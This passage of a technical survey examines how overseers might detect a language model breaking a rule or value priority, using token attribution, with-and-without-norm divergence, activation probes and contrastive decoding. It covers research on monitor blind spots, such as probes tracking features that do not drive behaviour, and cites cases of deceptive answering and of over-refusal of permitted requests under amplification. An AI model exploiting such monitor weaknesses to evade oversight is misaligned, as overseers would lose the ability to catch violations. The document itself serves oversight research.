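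In these instruction failures, the model broke a rule that was in its context. Each failure is therefore an error in the norm-conditioned prediction, which earlier sections used as the reference.

### The gap between two tokens

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. Tan and colleagues take the logit of the wrong token that the model wrote and subtract the logit of a contrast token, one that would have led to a correct answer:

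Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(contrast token).

Δℓ is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a gap of 1 means the wrong token is about 2.7 times as likely.

This gap has a simple relation to the log-ratio. If Δℓ_N is the gap with the norm in context and Δℓ_0 the gap without it, then

Δℓ_N − Δℓ_0 = log-ratio of the wrong token − log-ratio of the contrast token.

In the example of the neighbour's door, let "Sure" be the wrong token and "Sorry" the contrast token. The norm changes the gap from 1.25 to −2.08, a difference of about −3.33. Measuring this effect of the whole norm takes two runs. Attribution uses only the run with the norm and divides Δℓ_N among all the tokens in the context, including those of the norm, the request and the answer so far.

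### Relevance propagation

Tan and colleagues divide the gap with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for the kind of network that language models use. The procedure works backwards through the model:

1. Run the model on the text and assign Δℓ to the output as its "relevance".
2. Split the relevance of each number in the last layer among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If a value of 10 is the sum of 6 and 4, they receive 60% and 40% of its relevance.
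3. Where one number fed into several later ones, add up the shares it receives. Then repeat the split for the layer before, until the relevance reaches the input.
4. Add up the relevance within the list of numbers that represents each input token.

A positive total means the input token supported the wrong choice, and a negative total means it supported the contrast token. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for every input token.

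Proportional splitting works well for sums, but attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit for a product. AttnLRP splits it equally. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, although both orders compute the same function. In either case, setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24.

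### Locating the first wrong token

The method needs a wrong token and a contrast token, and most failures did not supply both.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

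Four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each named the first token at which the answer went wrong. Human annotators then checked the cases in which at least two of the models agreed. On IFEval, two or more models named exactly the same token in 74.3% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 89.2%. The stricter figure matters more because an attribution for a token three places away would identify the input words that drove a different token.

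The contrast token had to bring the answer back to a correct path when it replaced the wrong token. Tan and colleagues looked for one among the model's ten most likely tokens. If none worked, they consulted a larger model and finally chose by hand. They also required a gap of more than 1. They excluded about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 for lack of a contrast token. On EvalPlus, the most common reason for exclusion (43%) was that nobody could identify a first wrong token.

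The remaining failures each depend on a single word. An essay that never fully adopts the requested tone has no such word, so an overseer shouldn't expect a sharp peak in divergence to mark where it went wrong. Some of the excluded failures may still have had a decisive token, since a weak model can go wrong again after someone corrects its first mistake. The choice of contrast token seems to matter less. When the researchers tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most supported the error stayed the same.

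### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt is a request for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, with the instruction "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B begins with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. The contrast token is "and". In the small model's attribution, the word "commas" in the instruction has no negative relevance, so it doesn't count against the comma. In Qwen3-4B's attribution for the same text, the word has clearly negative relevance. Tan and colleagues describe the small model's error as underweighting, meaning that a relevant word has too little influence.

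Alternatively, mentioning commas may have made a comma more likely. In an appendix on the same case, AttnLRP gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". The two descriptions are compatible if these words strongly influenced the model towards using a comma. Across the small model's IFEval failures, the instructions' average relevance was not negative either.

The two explanations predict different results for the comparison with and without the norm. If the model ignored the instruction, both predictions favour the comma and the divergence is close to zero. If the instruction encouraged the comma, the log-ratio is positive at the token that breaks the rule. A monitor that flags tokens the norm makes less likely would miss the violation in both cases. Tan and colleagues did not run the model without the instruction, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

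*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing a model's system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. It computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's first-token predictions with and without the prompt. In a version of Llama trained to give these instructions priority, the divergence was clearly larger when the model obeyed them than when it didn't, as we would expect if disobedience came from giving them too little weight. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B showed no such difference.

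### Underweighting, and failures without an explanation

Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Among 20 of the smallest model's IFEval failures, 70% showed only underweighting, 5% showed only overweighting of irrelevant words, and 25% showed both. Overweighting was more common in code. One task asked for the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which could come in either order, so the loop had to start from the smaller one. Qwen3-0.6B started from a, and the attribution gave high relevance to an earlier "(a" in the prompt. That token contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

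Of the 57 failures the researchers analysed in detail, 23 showed no clear pattern in the input scores. For these, they traced relevance through the model's layers, which helped with some. In one, the prompt told the model to repeat the request first and then answer with names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets. The brackets in the instruction strongly supported the right token, but the word "First" in the instruction supported the wrong one more strongly. Comparing predictions with and without the whole instruction would show only the net effect of these opposing influences.

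Even then, a substantial share of the MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and had written 1.4, but the next digit it wrote was 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt is an obvious cause of an arithmetic error like this.

The labels also depend on the people reading the scores. Before they discussed the definitions, two annotators agreed on the pattern in 38.9% of 18 IFEval failures. After the discussion, they agreed on 83.3% of 24 EvalPlus failures. To call a word underweighted, annotators must judge how much weight it should have had from their own understanding of the task. The label may therefore reflect what seems plausible to them more than how the model produced the token.

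Interventions on attention offer some independent support for the idea that instruction failures come from underweighting the instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, improved instruction following by making models pay more attention to the instruction's words. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theory of why this works, in which models fail when other text in the context outweighs an applicable instruction. Extra attention might also help when the failure had another cause, so the improvement is consistent with underweighting but doesn't prove it.

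Tan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is weaker support. They ran Qwen3-1.7B and 4B on the smallest model's failures and found that the instruction's relevance became clearly negative, which they take as evidence of genuine improvement. But relevance adds up approximately to Δℓ, which was lower in the larger models, so the relevance of some part of the input had to become more negative. The relevance of the request and of the answer so far did too.

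### Hiding the highest-scoring words

To test whether the scores reflect what drives the model's predictions, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from the four benchmarks. They masked input tokens, starting with those that scored highest for supporting the wrong token, until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first.

| Attribution method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures in which the prediction changed |
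|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, a simpler variant | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Changing a prediction by hiding fewer than two tokens is good evidence that those tokens mattered, especially in GAIA2, where the context averages more than 12,000 tokens. But the researchers don't report how many randomly chosen tokens they would have to hide to get the same effect. Any change away from the wrong token also counts as a success, even if the model replaces the comma with a semicolon or nonsense.

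The test is also of little use for detecting underweighted instructions. It hides words that made the error more likely. An underweighted instruction did too little to prevent the error, so hiding it should change very little.

Other evidence suggests that missing influence is harder to detect than influence that is present. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, edited sentences in known ways, then checked whether attribution scores picked out the internal features of GPT-2 Small that the edits had affected. The AUROC was 0.792 when they added a clause expressing an opinion, but 0.520, barely better than guessing, when they deleted the one word that carried the opinion. They used an old, small model and methods other than AttnLRP, but the result is a reason to be more cautious about concluding that the model ignored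 a word than that a word caused the error.

### Do the scores match the effect of removing words?

You and colleagues compared AttnLRP's scores with the effect of removing each word in turn (leave-one-out). In BERT, an older language model that they had trained to classify reviews, the correlation was 0.22 on one dataset and 0.25 on another. CP-LRP reached 0.52 and 0.26. AttnLRP's correlations are low for a method that Tan and colleagues chose partly for its faithfulness.

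Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. If a prompt forbids commas twice, removing either sentence may change nothing, even though together they decide the outcome. In the same experiments, removing words cumulatively in the order of AttnLRP's scores reduced the model's output faster than removing them in leave-one-out order, so AttnLRP looks poor on one measure and very good on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that some common measures can be unfair when comparing methods whose scores have different averages.

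Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that they are right either. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, three methods produced feature rankings that correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but the rankings poorly matched the measured effects of changing those features. An overseer who ran a second attribution method to confirm the first could repeat its mistake.

The more reliable check is to change the input and run the model again. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive and should ideally be tested by intervention.

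### A joint test of divergence and attribution

Divergence shows that the norm would change the prediction at some word. Researchers can then use attribution to find which part of the norm may be responsible, and mask that part to check. No published study appears to have combined the three methods in this way.

The test would start with the tokens in the default answer where KL(p_0‖p_N) is high. For each one, the overseer would score how much each word of the norm contributed to the norm-conditioned copy's preference for a different token, as in the adaptation of PECoRe to default text, and rank the norm's clauses by their total scores. The overseer would then mask the top clause and measure the divergence again.

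Suppose a constitution has one clause about trespass and another about politeness, and the divergence at "Sure" is 1.08 nats. If masking the trespass clause reduces the divergence to 0.12 nats and masking the politeness clause reduces it only to 1.05, the trespass clause accounts for nearly all of the divergence. If the results are reversed, the model was responding to the politeness clause, and the token was flagged for a reason unrelated to trespass.

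| Clause's relevance | Divergence after masking it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Falls sharply | The clause drives the difference |
| High | Hardly changes | The attribution is wrong, or another clause makes the same demand |
| Low | Falls sharply | The attribution missed the clause |
| Low for every clause | Hardly changes for any of them | The difference comes from the norm's tone or mere presence, or from many clauses together |

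Masking two similar clauses at once would help separate the explanations in the second row. For the last row, the overseer could use the control with an unrelated rule.

Even the first row doesn't establish a violation. In the elephant example, the clause about harm to animals could well pass the test even if the model was applying it too strictly. The test also can't find violations with low divergence, and the small model's comma may be one of these.

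If the overseer masks a clause by deleting it, the context gets shorter and everything after the clause shifts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train their model on text with hidden tokens so that it can handle missing words, but most language models have had no such training. Replacing the clause with a neutral passage of the same length is probably safer, and replacing a low-scoring clause in the same way provides a control.

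Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that scoring only a prompt's direct influence on a word misses its indirect influence through text the model wrote earlier. This common objection to attribution has less force here because the default model wrote its answer without the norm, so the norm did not influence the earlier words.

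The attribution step may not be necessary. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes one sentence at a time from a retrieved document and measures how much the model's predictions for an answer change. An overseer could do the same with the clauses of a norm, recording the change at each token separately. Each run covers every token in the answer, so a constitution of 30 clauses needs 30 extra runs. AttnLRP needs a backward pass for each flagged token, so an answer with 80 flags needs 80 passes. Attribution saves work only when the constitution is long and few tokens are flagged, or when the overseer wants to know which words within a clause matter.

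Identifying the responsible clause is difficult in practice. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) tested methods for tracing an AI agent's action to its source, such as the policy that governed it or the message that supplied a booking number. With three small models, leave-one-out ranked the right source first in 32% to 45% of cases. The paper's best system, which combines contrastive gradients from several small models with a language model that settles disagreements, reached 64.5%. The paper judged answers by labels that people had checked against the visible record, not by experiments on the agent, so a method could be marked wrong for finding a real influence. An overseer should still expect the top-ranked clause to be wrong fairly often.

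A model's own account of which clause influenced it may be worthless, although asking for one would be easier. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a note in the system prompt gave an answer to the user's question. The model almost always followed the note, even when it was wrong. After training intended to make it report such influences, the model credited the note in only 2% of the cases where the note had affected its answer.

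## Value conflicts: what probes read from inside the model

A model's own account of what influenced it may be uninformative, but someone with access to the model's activations can train a probe on them instead. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) built probes for value conflicts, where divergence is hard to interpret because the effects of the two norms may cancel.

### Requests that set two values against each other

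Che and Wu defined ten values, including honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy and autonomy, and wrote 259 requests that cover ten pairs of these values. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest alone that night, which sets harmlessness against helpfulness. In another, a user wants a five-star review of a cousin's café but hasn't been there, which sets honesty against helpfulness. Another 120 requests cover six pairs in which both values protect someone, such as honesty and privacy.

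The models answered these requests under different system prompts. Some prompts gave one value priority in a single sentence. Others contained a constitution of up to 26 clauses, one of which settled the conflict. Che and Wu also reversed the deciding clause without changing the request or the other clauses. For example, a glowing review of the café violates a clause that puts honesty first but complies with the reversed clause, which puts helpfulness first. In some tests, the system prompt included no priority.

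Kimi K2.6, another language model, scored from 0 to 100 how far each response preserved each of the two values. It received the request, the response and definitions of the values, but not the priority clause, so the clause couldn't influence its scores. Che and Wu left out near-ties, where the difference between the two scores, y, was within 15 points of zero, and counted a response as a violation if it favoured the lower-priority value. When Kimi rescored 1,000 responses under a different rubric, 98.6% of the labels stayed the same, so the labels were consistent, though people might still disagree with them.

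The prompts that state no priority are the closest to an overseer's situation, because the model answers by default and the researchers compare its answer with the constitution afterwards. On one set of these prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's average score favoured the lower-priority value in eight of the ten pairs. For the pair where the constitution ranks privacy above autonomy, the average was 71.5 points in favour of autonomy. Many of these value conflicts are therefore also norm conflicts.

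### The priority margin

The obvious approach is to train a separate probe for each pair of values, but then every new pair needs its own labelled violations. Che and Wu tested whether labels from some pairs could serve for others:

1. For each labelled pair of values i and j, fit a linear formula that predicts y from the activations. Its weights define a direction, w_ij, in the space of activations.
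2. Find the few directions that best summarise all the w_ij, and stack them as the rows of a matrix A. In the main tests, A is a single shared axis.
3. Give each value a loading, λ_i, so that the differences between loadings match the pairs' directions along that axis as closely as possible.

The priority margin is then

m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j)ᵀ A h,

where h is the model's activation, rescaled to a standard range, at a chosen layer and token. A higher margin predicts that the response will favour value i.

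Suppose the gap in loadings is 0.8 between harmlessness and helpfulness and 0.6 between honesty and helpfulness. The gap between harmlessness and honesty must then be 0.2, even though nobody has labelled a conflict between those two. With one axis, the size of the gap doesn't affect how the responses to a pair rank, because it multiplies all their positions on the axis by the same number. For honesty and privacy in Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.93 even though the gap was only 0.007. The wrong sign, however, reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

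The margin predicts which value a response will preserve, and the overseer then applies the rule to that prediction. If a response has a 70% chance of favouring helpfulness over honesty, it has a 70% chance of violating a clause that puts honesty first and a 30% chance of violating one that puts helpfulness first. This avoids a problem that Sadhu and colleagues found in compliance detectors, whose verdicts hardly changed when the rule did. But it works only for rules that rank one value above another, which excludes rules such as a ban on commas.

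### How well the margin predicts violations

Che and Wu first built each readout without any labels for the pair it had to predict. The average AUROC over pairs was between 0.69 and 0.81 in five models (Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5). They calculated AUROC separately for each version of the priority clause, so a readout couldn't score higher by detecting which version was in force. The averages cover 9 to 12 pairs depending on the model, which makes the models hard to compare. The readouts also used activations from the whole response, so these results don't show that they could give an early warning.

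For early warnings, Che and Wu kept the shared axis but used labels from the target pair to fit the readout. They tested it on three pairs in the Qwen2.5 models:

| Setting | Probe | Text classifier | Clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority stated, last token of the prompt | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Priority stated, full response | 0.87–0.92 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.69–0.72 |
| No priority stated, last token of the prompt | 0.73–0.79 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.50 |

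These figures pool both versions of the clause, so where a priority was stated, the baseline is about 0.70, the score from knowing only which clause was in force, rather than 0.5. Before the response began, the text classifier, which counts words and pairs of words, did no better than that, so it was a weak baseline for the probe. A language model asked to guess the outcome from the request would have been a stronger one, but Che and Wu don't report that comparison. Given the full response, the classifier came within 0.09 of the probe in every setting.

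The last row is the most relevant here. Che and Wu trained the probe on prompts that stated a priority and applied it unchanged to prompts that didn't. Before the model had written a word, its activations gave some indication of whether the answer would break a priority that was not in its context. This indication is far from reliable, and Che and Wu supplied the probe with information that an overseer may lack, namely which two values were in conflict and which should win.

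The shared axis seems to detect more than a coming refusal. When Che and Wu estimated a refusal direction and removed it from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, most of the predictive signal remained. Refusals were also rare. The judge marked only five of Mistral's 15,160 responses as refusals, so these conflicts mostly affected the content of the answers.

### When both values are protective

The readouts that used no labels from the target pair did almost as well as ones fitted to that pair when the conflict involved helpfulness or autonomy, but they were weaker when both values were protective. Nine of the original ten pairs include helpfulness or autonomy, and the axis seems to represent a broad contrast between going along with the user and holding back. A conflict between one person's privacy and honesty towards another doesn't fit that contrast well, since either value can be a reason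 to hold back.

The readouts failed on some of these pairs because the loadings were in the wrong order, and on others because the shared axis was unsuitable. Privacy appeared in only one of the original ten pairs, so there was very little evidence for its loading. When Che and Wu extrapolated from those ten pairs to honesty and privacy in Qwen2.5-14B, the sign was wrong in 88% of random resamples of the requests. Adding the other protective pairs reduced the problem. For fairness and privacy, the direction fitted to the pair was nearly at right angles to the shared axis in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, so even the correct sign would have helped little. More labelled pairs could correct a wrong sign, but a pair that the axis misses needs additional axes.

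Conflicts between protective values were also harder to label. For the Qwen2.5 models, 45.6% of the judgements on these pairs were decisive, compared with 81.2% on the original ten pairs. An overseer who trained a probe on helpfulness and harmlessness would have little reason to trust it on a conflict between honesty and privacy, which a constitution may well have to settle.

### Do models register that they will break an instruction?

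In earlier work, *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar signal with ordinary instructions. They trained probes to predict from the first token whether a response would follow its instruction. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but it fell to 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing, on new types of instruction. The direction the probes found also depended on how the prompt was phrased.

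*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer signal when a developer's instruction contradicted the user's. In one of its 41 conflicts, the system prompt asks for JSON, a data format, and the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B could follow nearly all the instructions when nothing opposed them, but it followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on the activations at the prompt's last token predicted which side would win with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each outcome). A classifier given only the conflict, the wording of each instruction and which side had asked for what reached 80%, so the 17-point difference is a better measure of what the activations add than the 97% alone.

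A model that is about to override its developer can therefore carry information about the outcome before it writes anything. That information may not represent the outcome as a violation, because in this conflict "the answer will be prose" and "the answer will break the developer's rule" are true in the same cases. The instructions concerned format, wording and style, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to safety.

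Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, appear to contradict this. Their probes for nine kinds of instruction had an accuracy of about 50% before the response and between 85% and 95% during it. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and plan little beforehand. However, the researchers supplied the responses rather than letting the models write them. They created failures by pairing a prompt with a response that was correct for a different one, such as a 20-word sentence for a prompt that asked for five words. A prompt's activations are the same whichever response follows, so a probe could hardly have beaten chance before the response began. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a probe can detect that a model is about to violate an instruction in its own response.

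They also found that a single probe trained on all nine kinds of instruction did worse than most of the specialised ones, and that probes for one kind often failed on another. Together with Heo and colleagues' result, this suggests that an overseer can't train one probe for "breaking a rule" and expect it to cover a new rule. Sadhu and colleagues found the same limit with a probe for compliance and safety. Its AUROC on a new dataset averaged 0.73, but fell to about chance when they withheld every dataset of the same family from training.

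A probe's accuracy can also come from something much simpler than an internal signal. A classifier that counted words and never received the rule solved four of the seven public compliance benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues audited. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, a study of ingredient bans learned in training, Agarwal (2026) trained a probe to predict from the prompt which of five ingredients a recipe would leave out. It was right 83.8% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common outcome across the whole dataset would have scored 65.0%. But the recipes left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19%, so guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient scored 77.4%, which reduces the probe's advantage from 18.8 points to 6.4. Some of the remaining advantage may reflect which dishes usually contain soy sauce or sugar. Asking the model which ingredients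 it would use predicted its recipes better than the probe did, with 87.8% accuracy.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can beat every simple baseline without detecting what drives the behaviour. Training searches for any pattern in the activations that correlates with the outcome. If a model's violations in the training data mostly concern locks, a probe can predict them by detecting the topic, which the model may also use to choose vocabulary. Activations can also retain information that the model no longer uses.

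To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers change the activations and check how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as a word's part of speech from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much removing that property affected the predictions.

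In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

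Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score more than removing the shared ones did, so an overseer watching that score could see it move while the model's answers stayed almost the same. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False" and they didn't make the model more accurate, which suggests that even the shared features didn't control whether the model was honest.

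Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three standard kinds of probe to the same conflicts. All three separated the outcomes, but their directions had little in common, so accuracy alone could not identify which one affected behaviour. Adding the direction that separated the outcomes best to the model's activations raised how often it obeyed the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Adding a direction averaged from four separate probes raised the figure to 53.0%. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B along Che and Wu's directions also shifted its trade-offs, which is evidence that those directions have some effect on its behaviour, although Che and Wu don't claim to have found the mechanism the model normally uses.

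A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those activations, but replacing them had no effect. A probe's failure to recover information is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

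A probe can warn an overseer of violations even if the pattern it detects doesn't cause them. But a pattern that only correlates with violations may stop doing so when the topics change or developers retrain the model, and the overseer would need newly labelled examples to notice.

### The probe and the divergence on the same request

In the example of the unvisited café, a probe like Che and Wu's can score the request before the model writes the review, using activations from a single run with no norm in the context. The probe needs earlier answers labelled for honesty and helpfulness, and someone must specify that these are the values at stake. Divergence needs only the rule about honesty, not labels. It could also identify a particular phrase, such as "the best coffee I've had all year", whereas Che and Wu's probe gives one score for the response.

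Divergence can also be computed before the model picks its first token, but it covers only that token. If both copies would open with "Here's a review", divergence is low even if the reviews would differ completely after that. The activations, however, can contain information about the rest of the answer.

Nobody appears to have compared the two signals, so we don't know whether one predicts the other or whether they catch the same violations. The nearest comparison is about grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe's scores for sentences correlated only moderately with the probabilities the model gave them, and that adding the probabilities to the probe improved it little. A sentence's probability also depends on things other than grammar, such as how common its words are. Taking the difference between two predictions should cancel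 some of these effects, so divergence may agree with probes more closely than this result suggests.

Che and Wu's materials would suit a direct test. A researcher could take each model's default answers to the prompts without a priority clause, run the model again on the same answers with the clause in context, and use the divergence to rank the answers by how likely they are to be violations. The existing labels could then be used to calculate an AUROC to compare with the probe's 0.73 to 0.79. The existing reversed clauses would serve as a control. If the divergence reflects what the clause requires, "the best coffee I've had all year" should become less likely when the clause puts honesty first, but not when it puts helpfulness first.

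The closest evidence on how that test might turn out comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which compares how likely a model is to write a forbidden word with and without the instruction to avoid it. Among prompts where the model strongly favoured the word, the results were:

| With the instruction, the model | Probability of the word without it | Probability of the word with it |
|---|---|---|
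| Avoided the word | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Wrote the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

If we count only two outcomes, the forbidden word and anything else, a rough calculation from the reported figures gives a KL(p_0‖p_N) of about 1.17 nats in the first row and 0.03 in the second. Part of this difference comes from sorting the rows by what the model did under the instruction. But without the instruction, the model would break the rule about equally often in both rows. A monitor using divergence would flag the violations that the instruction could have prevented and miss most of the others.

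Comparing predictions with and without the norm misses failures that remain when the norm is stated. A probe can still catch these failures because it predicts what the default model will do.

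## Pushing the model along the difference: contrastive decoding and activation steering

Stating a norm sometimes changes a model's prediction too little to change what it writes. If the change favours compliance, enlarging it should make the model comply more often. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tested this on five open models. For each token, they ran the model with both a custom system prompt and a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They drew the token from a distribution that exaggerated the difference between the two predictions.

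### Scaling the gap between two predictions

If z_N and z_0 are the logits with the custom and the default prompt, the exaggerated prediction is

p_α = softmax(z_N + α(z_N − z_0)).

The softmax turns logits into probabilities, and α sets the strength. At α = 0 the model simply follows the custom prompt. Written with probabilities, the formula is

p_α(v) ∝ p_N(v) × [p_N(v) / p_0(v)]^α,

so each token gains or loses probability according to its log-ratio. In the example of the neighbour's door, it gives:

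| Opening token | Default p_0 | With the norm (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.966 | 0.992 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.008 |

The formula would do the same to the greeting in the other version of that example, so a rule about trespass would make the model almost certain to say "Hello" instead of "Hi". Amplifying the difference therefore tests whether it is mostly a matter of tone. If it were, amplifying it would change the model's tone without changing its compliance.

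Dong and colleagues ran the test on IFEval, moving each prompt's constraints into the system prompt. The strict scores were:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

Every model improved at α = 1, Llama by 8.5 points and the others by between 1 and 2.5. The average gain is 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives 5.2. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

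The gains at α = 1 are encouraging for an overseer because they come from failures with the instruction already in context. In those cases the difference pointed in the right direction but was too small. But if an instruction forbidding commas made a comma more likely by mentioning them, amplification would make it more likely still. The scores are net of any such cases, so they don't show how common those cases are.

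Amplification also made the wording of the instructions matter less. Across five phrasings of the same constraints, strict scores ranged from 56.8 to 63.8 without amplification and from 65.0 to 68.6 at α = 1. A weakly worded norm may therefore shift the prediction in much the same direction as a strongly worded one, but by a smaller amount.

The effects were larger where the prompt went against the model's training. Prompt-Steering measures how far statements about a persona shift a model's answers on politics, ethics and personality. Qwen2.5-7B's score on it rose from 0.60 to 0.73 out of 1 at α = 2, which the paper reports as a 13% gain. Qwen2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems at α = 0 when asked to play a student who is bad at mathematics, but only 11% at α = 2. Its accuracy also fell when it was asked to play a good student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

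Extending the door example suggests one reason for the damage at high strength. Suppose the vocabulary also contains an odd token with a probability of 0.00001 by default and 0.001 with the norm stated. The ratio is 100, so the token's probability rises to about 3% at α = 1 and 44% at α = 2. Ratios between very small probabilities are often noise, so a high α can make the model produce tokens that have little to do with the norm. A single token's log-ratio is unreliable as a warning signal for the same reason. KL(p_0‖p_N) is largely unaffected by such tokens because it weights each token's log-ratio by its default probability, which is close to zero here.

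### A push towards refusal that the answers don't show

OffTopicEval gives a model a specialised role, such as medical assistant, and tests whether it answers requests within that role and refuses all others. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompt subtracted | α | Answers requests within its role | Refuses requests outside it | Refuses outside requests written to trick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
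| None | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Opposite rule | 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

With the default prompt as the contrast, the model refused more requests of every kind. At α = 2, it refused over half of the requests it was supposed to answer. The difference between the two predictions therefore reflected a general tendency to refuse as well as the rule about staying in role.

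The push towards refusal was too weak to show in the prompted model's own answers, since it still answered 98.9% of the requests within its role. A monitor that scores the size of the difference between the two copies of the model could still pick up the push and raise false alarms on proper medical answers that both copies would give.

In the last row, Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt in the contrast with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. Refusals of outside requests rose by 45 points, less than with the default prompt at α = 2, but the model still answered nearly all requests within its role. Subtracting the opposite rule probably cancels some of the effect that any strict system prompt has on a model. But the method caught few of the requests written to trick the model, although Dong and colleagues write that it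 is particularly useful for such requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of ordinary outside requests fell from 65.5% to 53.4%.

An overseer could compare the model's predictions under the norm with its predictions under the opposite norm, instead of its predictions with no norm. This would remove some of the general caution from the signal. But neither prediction would then be the model's default, so a large difference would show that the norm matters in that case but not that the default departs from it.

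### Forerunners

Researchers had earlier contrasted predictions to improve a model's text, for example to make it less toxic, but the same contrast can also reveal hidden differences. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, gave a model two versions of a sentence and generated text that was likely after one and unlikely after the other. They multiplied each token's probability by exp(λΔ), where Δ is the token's probability after the first version minus its probability after the second, and λ sets the strength of the contrast.

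In one test, the language model T5 completed a sentence about why an aspiring doctor failed "her" or "his" interview at a hospital. It ordinarily continued both versions with "was too nervous". At λ = 50, the continuation was "wore the wrong outfit to her interview" for the woman and "did not have the required skills and experience" for the man. In a similar test with names, at λ = 10, the share of T5's continuations that raters called biased rose from 10% to 45% for Egyptian men and stayed at zero for American men.

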